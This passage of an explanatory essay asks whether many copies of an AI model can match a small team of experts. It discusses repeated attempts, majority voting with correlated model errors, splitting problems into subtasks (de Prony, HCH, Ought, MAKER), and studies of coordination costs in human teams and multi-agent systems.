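Astra solved two conjectures every time it tried them, but failed on 56 others in all 172 attempts, with two to five attempts at each. If all 56 had the same chance of success per attempt, that chance would probably be below about 1.7%. A thousand attempts at each would solve virtually all of them if the chance were 1%, but only about one in a hundred if it were 0.001%. The 172 failures are consistent with either figure, and also with zero. Testing this with a thousand attempts at each would cost about $17 million at $300 an attempt.

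Others have since solved more of the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. At least a dozen conjectures that Astra failed to solve in Epoch's runs were therefore solvable. It is unclear how much of this progress came from more attempts and how much from greater ability.

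A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. The low scores may therefore understate what the models could prove on paper.

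### Voting

If there is no verifier, the copies can vote. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes when this should work for questions with two possible answers. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

Adding voters can quickly make the majority more accurate. If 25 voters are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. But if each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority of 25 is right only about 31% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

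Majority voting therefore suits tasks where competent reasoners usually get the answer but sometimes slip. Copies can also vote on each small step of a long task. Voting fails when only one copy in a thousand has the right idea, because the other 999 will outvote it. A verifier can pick out a correct answer even if only one copy finds it.

*When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* discusses a chess experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the games of mediocre players. The model played better than any of them when it always chose the move it rated most likely. This is close to taking a vote among the players, which removes the occasional blunders that most of them would avoid. A model trained on stronger players did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that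 the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Players at the higher level share more of their mistakes, and a vote doesn't correct shared mistakes.

### Errors that copies share

Copies of one program share training data and parameters, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a model averages 75% on a set of yes-or-no questions. If it has a 75% chance of getting each question right, a majority vote of 25 copies will get 99.7% right on average. If it is always right on three-quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, the vote will get 75% right with any number of copies.

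Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose n judgments each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent judgments has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the n correlated ones are worth:

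effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between copies, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. If five independent judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, whereas the majority of a thousand independent judges would be right almost every time. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces a thousand copies to the equivalent of about 91 independent judges.

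In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth about 2.6 votes.

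The panel was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between 72% and 94%.

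People make correlated errors too. In similar calculations, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answer is defined as the majority view of human readers. If models share a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence that most people reject, Kohli's method counts it as a shared error.

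Results are similar for questions with firmer answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, agreement was 42%, against 13% by chance.

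More accurate models were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer when they erred, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One possible reason is that better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions that contain a trap. If this trend continues, replacing the copies with more capable ones will improve individual answers but reduce the benefit of each extra vote.

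A test on Colombian law shows how coverage and voting can differ on the same questions. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The best single model got 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A reliable way to check answers would have raised the group's score far more than adding another hundred voters.

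Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured this on hard science questions by combining how often both models err with how often they give the same answer when they do. Across four pairs, the measure ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. A few well-chosen different models might therefore help more than a thousand copies of the best one, although choosing them requires questions with known answers.

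### How varied the attempts are

Multiple-choice tests show which errors models share, but a research group also needs varied ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar the responses were. Responses to different requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models to the same request were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

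In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison was too easy. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither team measured how similar a group of people's responses would be.

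Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a fire or a glacier. A vote among such responses would almost always choose the river and discard the rarer ideas. The repetition matters less for a search with a good verifier, because a thousand attempts would still turn up many of those ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the wording of the request reliably made the responses more varied.

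The proofs from FrontierMath Erdős suggest that copies can vary in harder work too. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of conjecture 126. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same. All of these attempts succeeded, however, and nobody has compared the 172 failures in the same way. If most of those attempts got stuck at the same point, further copies would probably get stuck there as well.

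### Diversity against ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a team with varied approaches can beat a team of the best individual problem solvers. In their computer model, 2,000 points lie on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver has three step lengths, each between 1 and 12. From its current point it tries its steps in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none of the three does. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none can find an improvement.

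Hong and Page compared the ten solvers that scored best alone with ten chosen at random. The random team usually scored about two points higher. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places, whereas a random team was more likely to include a solver that could keep going.

They also proved that if the pool of solvers is large enough, a random team beats an equally large team of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best point, that one solver is better on average than all the others, and that for every point short of the best some solver can find an improvement. The pool may contain many solvers of the same type, so in a very large pool the team of the best individuals consists entirely of copies of the best solver. The copies all get stuck at the same points, while a large random team has some member who can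 continue from each one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson challenged this result in 2014. She showed that the theorem needed a further condition to be true, and argued that the corrected version was trivial because its assumptions already guarantee that the varied team can always make progress and that a team of clones cannot. She also argued that the computer model demonstrated the value of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity did explain the random teams' success in the model.

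Thompson's objection about triviality is strong if the theorem is meant to guide hiring at universities or companies. Real teams of leading experts are not clones, and nothing guarantees that a random group will include, for each partial solution, someone who can improve on it. But a thousand copies of one program are very close to the clones in the theorem. Ten specialists who are individually no better than the program could beat the thousand copies if one of them can improve on the solution where every copy gets stuck.

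The copies have two advantages over Hong and Page's clones. The copies' attempts are partly random, so they can follow different paths, and their owner can give them different instructions, background reading or notes from earlier work. Neither advantage guarantees the kind of variety that helps solve problems. A thousand copies might write proofs that look quite different but all miss the same useful construction.

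## Splitting a hard problem into easier parts

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony took charge of producing new logarithm and trigonometric tables, meant to be larger and more precise than any before. France was dividing the right angle into 100 units instead of 90 degrees, so it needed new trigonometric tables. The few mathematicians who understood the formulas could never have done all the arithmetic. De Prony drew on Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation, and decided to divide up the calculations in the same way.

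In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, De Prony recalled dividing his staff into three groups. Four or five excellent mathematicians worked out the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight calculators who knew some higher mathematics turned the formulas into starting values and instructions. The third group did the arithmetic, and Charles Babbage's *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832) puts its size at sixty to eighty. Nine-tenths of these workers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

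The method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. Someone given only the starting numbers 1, 3 and 2 can therefore list the squares without multiplying. Adding 3 to 1 gives 4, adding 2 to 3 gives the next difference, 5, and adding 5 to 4 gives 9. Logarithms follow no pattern this simple, but a few layers of differences reproduce them closely enough over a short stretch of the table, so a worker needed only a sheet with the starting numbers at the top.

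One wrong difference makes every row below it wrong. But the end of one sheet has to match the start of the next, so a planner who has calculated both starting points can detect an error without redoing the sums. Babbage reported that de Prony's planners could check the finished work without repeating it or even looking at all of it.

Babbage concluded that an employer who divides up a job can pay for only the skill each step needs. One person doing the whole job would have to be good enough for the hardest step but would spend most of the time on easy ones. De Prony still needed talented people to plan the work. Hiring more workers to add and subtract would have finished the tables sooner, but it would not have led to the discovery of the method of differences.

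Splitting work efficiently doesn't guarantee a useful product. The modern reconstruction in Roegel's *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011) fills 47 volumes, but nobody ever printed the original tables in full. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) treats them as a white elephant.

### A tree of small questions

Arithmetic is easy to split because a long sum already consists of short ones. It is less obvious that people can divide reasoning this way. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that studied the question, starts with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but thinks so fast that you see its answer immediately. In the next step, each copy gets 100 assistants of its own.

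With two layers of assistants, 10,101 people work for 15 minutes each, or about 2,500 hours. A third layer brings the total to about 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work, though you still work for only 15 minutes. Factored cognition means dividing thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks like these, which people can do without knowing the larger question.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described an unlimited version in 2016. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult the machine too, which imitates another Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

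If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. The tree can finish if each Hugh passes on only smaller questions. If the Hugh at the top is asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C, and send these down. The Hugh who receives A might ask for proofs of three simpler lemmas. At some level the lemmas become easy enough that the Hughs there can prove them directly and send the proofs back up.

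Christiano hoped to train AI systems to imitate a tree of this kind, so that they would become more capable than people while still reflecting human judgment. For that to work, the tree must be able to do more than its members can. It can clearly do more than one person can in 15 minutes. A bolder claim is that it could reach results that no member would reach alone in a lifetime, without anyone in the tree understanding the whole.

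One optimist in a discussion of HCH considered a tree of people ten levels deep, in which each person has a day to think and can pass ten questions down to the next level. He guessed that the tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, provided people could pass along references to longer documents. This would take about 1.1 billion person-days of thought, or three million person-years. Physicists took about 250 years to get from the invention of calculus to general relativity, but each of them could study for decades.

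### Insights that don't fit into a day

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a tree could make such discoveries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the essay with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined copies of an intelligent worker who starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of it, and then stops existing. He asked how any number of these workers could invent Hessian-free optimization.

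This method trains neural networks using both the slope of the network's error and the curvature, meaning how the slope changes. For a network with a million parameters, a full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries. The method gets the information it needs without constructing the full table.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no simple metaphor. Someone without calculus can think of curvature as acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would explain the method well enough for that person to use it in a design. Even if one existed, probably only someone who understood calculus would find it. A worker who has just learned algebra could then neither come up with the idea nor explain it to the next worker.

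He saw one way around this. The one-day workers could carry out the steps of an AI program far cleverer than they are. They would be like the man in a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. But then the insight would come from the program, and its success wouldn't show that a group of ordinary reasoners can outthink its members. Yudkowsky's main concern was that well-meaning workers who understand only fragments of the work cannot tell whether the whole is doing harm.

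Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far people can decompose thinking, and that experiments should settle it. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of his proposal asked one sceptic whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, really could not match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic agreed that they plausibly could, although they would use about 1,900 years of work to do it. He still doubted that ten million ten-minute shifts, about 190 years of thought, could replace one scientist's week unless the people became "human transistors" in a machine they did not understand.

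The length of a shift matters because each new worker must first catch up. If a shift lasts T hours and catching up takes c hours, the share left for new work is

1 − c/T

Spending one day of a five-day week on reading leaves 80% of the time for work, but spending eight minutes of a ten-minute shift on reading leaves only 20%. As a project grows, the reading time c tends to grow too, and if it reaches the shift length T, the project stops no matter how many workers are available. Good summaries can limit c, but only if somebody can tell what to leave out. The same problem arises when a language model keeps condensing its work into notes.

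The defenders answered that people can divide the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory consists of two constraints, a different person can take responsibility for each, and nobody needs to hold both in mind. They also argued that people can divide among themselves anything they can state formally, since intuition only gets to the conclusion faster. This explains well how people could use calculus once somebody had written down its rules, but not how people who lack the concepts would come to write them.

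The defenders suggested searching for creative insights by brute force, with some members of the tree proposing ideas and others checking them. This again relies on making many attempts, so it has the same limits as that method.

Another commenter worried about problems in which progress on one branch should change the work on the others. A defender replied that a worker could rerun the other branch whenever its results were needed. The extra computation did not concern him, because Christiano planned to train a network on small pieces of the tree rather than run all of it. But a thousand copies competing with ten specialists do have to spend computation on their reruns.

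### What Ought found

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tried very short shifts in a game called Relay, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. One puzzle was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player read the notes and code left by earlier players, worked for ten minutes and handed over to someone new. A single player would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

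The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug remained until the last of the 41 players. One participant recalled that some problems came with so many notes that reading them took his whole ten-minute turn. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

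Relay is only weak evidence against splitting up work. The 48 hours come to an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many chains may have been too short. Few players had much practice, and no comparison group worked alone under the same conditions.

Ought then ran experiments with trees of questions. In 2019 it moved from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of other people's work (Ought, *What we do and why*, 2019). In one evaluation experiment, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and make a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

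The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered a single step. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones.

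People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the group was right about 34 of the 49 claims, or 69%. It accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the judgments, and accuracy fell to 59% and 55% with two other settings. Ought also couldn't establish that subclaims helped, since simpler arguments with quotations alone reached 65%.

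The failures are more informative than the percentages because they show how cutting a review into short quotations removed information the judges needed. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the second expert struggled to fit this into a short quotation. In another review, a long paragraph conveyed approval of a film although no single sentence in it did. Each judge could have understood these reviews by reading them in full, which takes a few minutes.

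In 2018, a defender of Christiano's proposal expected good demonstrations of splitting up tasks like Yudkowsky's within one or two years. Two years later, the same person was still broadly happy with the work but admitted that progress had been much slower than hoped.

### Long chains and small errors

Even a perfect division into steps can fail if there are many of them. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the result, then n steps all succeed with probability

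(1 − e)ⁿ

A worker who makes errors on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, the worker's error rate must be no higher than about one in 1.4 million.

Suppose three workers do each step independently and the majority decides. In the worst case, where wrong answers always agree, the majority errs with probability 3e² − 2e³, where e is each worker's error rate. An error rate of 1% then falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 97%. The table continues the calculation with more voters.

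| Voters at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 3 | 97% | 74% | effectively 0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The workers have to vote at every step. If three workers each complete all 100 steps alone and compare answers only at the end, the chance that at least two are right is 30%, although they have done the same amount of work.

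Here too, voting does not correct errors that the copies share. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading every copy, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is at most 37%, however many copies vote.

A good check can replace many of the voters. If a worker errs on 1% of steps, and a test catches 99% of those errors so the worker can retry, about one step in 10,000 ends up wrong. The chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is then about 90%. People often do better than the simple formula predicts because they notice when something looks odd and go back.

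### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi, using a system called MAKER. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the 20 disks in the experiment required 1,048,575 moves, all of which MAKER made correctly.

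Its agents ran on a small, inexpensive language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent chose one move and wrote down the resulting position. The system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these flaws tended to signal confusion. Waiting for a lead takes fewer votes than using a panel of fixed size, because easy steps finish quickly. With a 1% error rate, a required lead of four votes would give a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle, with an average of about four votes per step.

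The agents' instructions contained the overall strategy and the current position, and the designers had already decided that each agent would make a single move, so the agents didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. A simple method has long been known. On every other move, the smallest disk goes one peg along, always in the same direction. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A short computer program can follow this rule and finish in about a second.

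The experiment tested execution and was not presented as a test of anything more. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses the same puzzle for this reason, noting that classical algorithms can solve it but that it shows whether a system of models can keep reasoning correctly over many moves. MAKER's agents correspond to de Prony's adders and subtractors. With voting, they were reliable enough to carry out a very long plan that someone else had supplied.

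*LEAD* (2026) tests the same kind of isolation. The model sees only the current position, so its own earlier reasoning can't confuse it, but it also can't notice an earlier mistake. If a wrong move leads to a legal position, the next agent sees no sign of the error and continues from there.

### What a workable split needs

A worker can take over part of a problem only if the statement of that part contains everything the worker needs. Instructions to add two columns or move one disk meet this condition. A question about the age of a film's characters fails it if the evidence is scattered through a review the worker can't see. A lemma written in Lean meets the condition because its statement includes every assumption. The mathematicians formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem use a graph of such statements to divide the work.

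Checking each part separately is not always enough, because the parts also have to fit together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds while another read the figures as newton-seconds. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean prevents this kind of mismatch by checking both the proof of every lemma and the argument that derives the theorem from the lemmas.

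Finally, someone has to work out how to divide the problem. De Prony relied on a handful of mathematicians for this, MAKER on its designers, and Ought's judges on experts who had read the whole review. The Relay players had to make their own plans in ten-minute shifts, and they solved four of 40 problems.

The thousand mathematicians could look for a way to split the problem by trial and error. In the earlier example, they had a 90% chance of proving twenty lemmas if fifty copies attempted each one, so testing one plan takes one attempt from each of the thousand copies. Suppose each attempt needs a forty-hour week of thought, which takes a copy 48 minutes. If one plan in a hundred is sound, the copies will need about a hundred rounds, or a little over three days. If one in a million is sound, they will need about 91 years. They could shorten this by looking for counterexamples to the lemmas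 before trying to prove them. A mathematician with good judgment would save far more time by not proposing most of the bad plans, but that judgment is a matter of individual ability.

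## Coordination gains and losses in teams

De Prony's calculators filled in their sheets separately, and MAKER's agents each made one move without consulting the others. But expert teams talk as they work. Talking takes time, but it can lead a group to answers that none of its members would have found alone.

### Groups that beat their best member

Because of Lorge and Solomon's objection, it is fairer to compare a group of four with the best of four people who work separately than with an average individual. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues made this comparison for groups of two to five people.

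Each of ten letters stood for a different digit, and the participants had to work out which. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, made a guess about the code and learned whether the guess was right. A well-chosen equation reveals a lot. For example, the ten letters always add up to 45, so the answer to that sum shows which letters stand for 4 and 5.

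Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs did worse than the larger groups, and Scientific American reported that they performed only as well as two people working separately. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on similar puzzles.

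These groups did better than the Oregon course outline predicts. In that outline, a group matches but does not exceed its best member when one member's success is enough for the group to succeed. The puzzle suits groups because anyone who has a good idea can show the others that it works. Groups did less well when they had to discover a general rule from examples. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four found correct rules only about as well as the second-best of four individuals, although they rejected implausible rules as well as the best individual did.

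Teams benefit partly because members catch each other's mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment in which Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and groups of four. Nobody solved the last two problems, but most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. Such checking should work less well among copies of one program because they share many errors.

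### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 58,000 people voted during the game, according to its organiser, Microsoft (1999). After each of Kasparov's moves they had 24 hours to vote on a reply, and the most popular move was played. Four strong teenage players served as coaches, and each recommended a move independently (Marko and Haworth, *The Kasparov-World Match*, 1999). After four months and 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

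The crowd still played far better than most of its members could have. Kasparov said he put more energy into this game than into any other and often couldn't tell who was winning. An earlier crowd had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, another former champion. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen attributes the difference to how the 1999 team organised itself.

Irina Krush, one of the coaches, read the discussion forum, corresponded with stronger players and published a tree of possible moves and replies. The tree recorded the best arguments for and against each line, so people didn't waste time on lines that others had refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. A commenter on Nielsen's essay estimated that Kasparov's rating was 300 to 400 points above hers. Under the standard rating formula, she would be expected to score 9% to 15% of the points against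 him in ordinary games.

Weak voters did little harm because their votes were scattered. Suppose 5,000 people vote on a position with 30 legal moves. If half of them choose at random, each move gets about 83 of their votes. If the other half divide equally between two sensible moves, those two get another 1,250 votes each. The result then depends on the people who follow good advice, so the number of voters is a poor measure of how many people contributed to the analysis. Kasparov said he had really been playing against Krush's management team. Krush disagreed and pointed to the many people whose ideas had shaped her recommendations.

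The game is a poor test of numbers against ability for other reasons too. Both sides used chess programs, Kasparov had advisers of his own, and he could read much of the World's discussion. A day per move also gave weaker players time to check lines that Kasparov would have calculated faster at the board.

A crowd did better in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd forced a draw by repeating the position. Carlsen said it had played "very, very sound chess" but perhaps not the most enterprising moves. This crowd also had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*. Voting removes many individual blunders, which may be enough for a draw.

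### What coordination costs

Steiner described the cost of working together with a simple formula:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

In the 1880s the French engineer Max Ringelmann measured this loss for people pulling on a rope. Eight men together pulled only about half as hard as the sum of their separate efforts. Part of the loss came from pulling at slightly different moments, a failure of coordination. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues found that blindfolded people pulled less hard when they wrongly believed that others were pulling with them, so motivation matters too.

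Fred Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, described a similar problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose ten programmers have ten weeks of work left, or 100 person-weeks. Their manager hires five more, and each newcomer needs six weeks of full-time training from one of the original ten. During those six weeks, the other five programmers complete 30 person-weeks of work. All fifteen then need 4.7 weeks for the remaining 70, so the project finishes in 10.7 weeks instead of ten.

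A larger team also has more people to keep informed. Among n people, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. If each person works 40 hours a week and must spend half an hour with every colleague, the hours left for the team's own work are

n × (40 − 0.5(n − 1))

This total peaks at 820 hours, with 40 or 41 people. Eighty people have 40 hours left between them, the same as one person working alone.

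Few large organisations expect everyone to talk to everyone else. In a strict hierarchy, everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior, so n people need only n − 1 links, or 999 for a thousand people. If each link takes half an hour of conversation a week and nobody has more than ten subordinates, each person spends at most five and a half hours a week in these conversations, however large the organisation grows.

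The drawback of a hierarchy is that messages between distant colleagues must pass through several people. If each manager has ten subordinates, a thousand people need three levels below the top, and a discovery at the bottom of one branch may take six steps to reach someone at the bottom of another. If each step preserves 90% of the useful detail, about 53% arrives. Some managers will also decide, reasonably but wrongly, that a detail isn't worth passing on. In models of research output, a parallelisation exponent represents the losses from adding researchers. It is below 1 if doubling the staff less than doubles effective effort.

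### Agent teams on an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether several AI agents do better than one given the same budget. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The study covers 260 combinations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five ways of organising the agents and six sets of tasks. Two of the task sets used only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn the ninth.

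One arrangement was a single agent. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned work and combined the results, while agents in decentralised teams debated each other directly. Hybrid teams had a leader but also allowed some direct conversation between agents. The table gives average success rates across the models, with the best and worst team arrangement for each set of tasks.

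| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |

The financial tasks divided naturally among agents. One could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business. Centralised teams did best on these tasks, with a success rate about 81% higher than a single agent's.

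The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Every team arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

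Coordination used up much of the budget. Across all the tasks, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralised team averaged 27.7. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team had about 170. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the size of a team more than triples its turns.

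When a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents usually made no difference or lowered the score. This rule correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the pattern, since single agents failed almost half the software repairs and teams still did no better.

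The 45% threshold may not apply to other kinds of work. Among the six sets of tasks, the one that divided most easily also had a low single-agent score, and the most sequential one had a fairly high score, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the agents' ability and how much from the tasks. The journal version treats the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between arrangements rather than a universal principle.

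Independent teams in this study failed 63% of their tasks and single agents failed 53%, so failures were only about 1.2 times as common in teams. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for Google's research blog, reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times. The full study defines this figure in terms of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, so it does not mean that teams failed 17.2 times as often.

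Equal budgets make the comparison fair for someone deciding how to spend a fixed sum, but not for the thousand mathematicians, because each of them brings its own thinking time. Ten copies that together do twice the work of one would fail an equal-budget test, yet an owner who wants to beat an expert team might gladly pay for them. The budgets were also tiny, since a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 4,800 tokens in 48 seconds.

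### Larger teams of agents

Other tests let total computation grow with the team. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, ran teams of one to eight agents on four models from 2024. The models were Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, each in a version with about 8 billion parameters and one with about 70 billion. All the agents in a team used the same model, but their instructions gave them different personalities and specialities. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent gave the final answer.

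Teams of the small models never showed a reliable gain over one agent. With the large models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the team grew. On abstract algebra, the large Qwen model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues added filler text to keep the conversation the same length, so longer input alone could not explain the fall.

Each of these percentages is based on only 51 answers, because Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and repeated each test three times. Four agents gave six more correct answers than two agents did, and four more than eight agents did. The general pattern across subjects is more convincing than the peak in any one subject.

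Kim and colleagues also tested teams of one, three, five, seven and nine agents. A better model did not make larger teams more useful. Performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier, and centralised teams' gains diminished beyond five agents.

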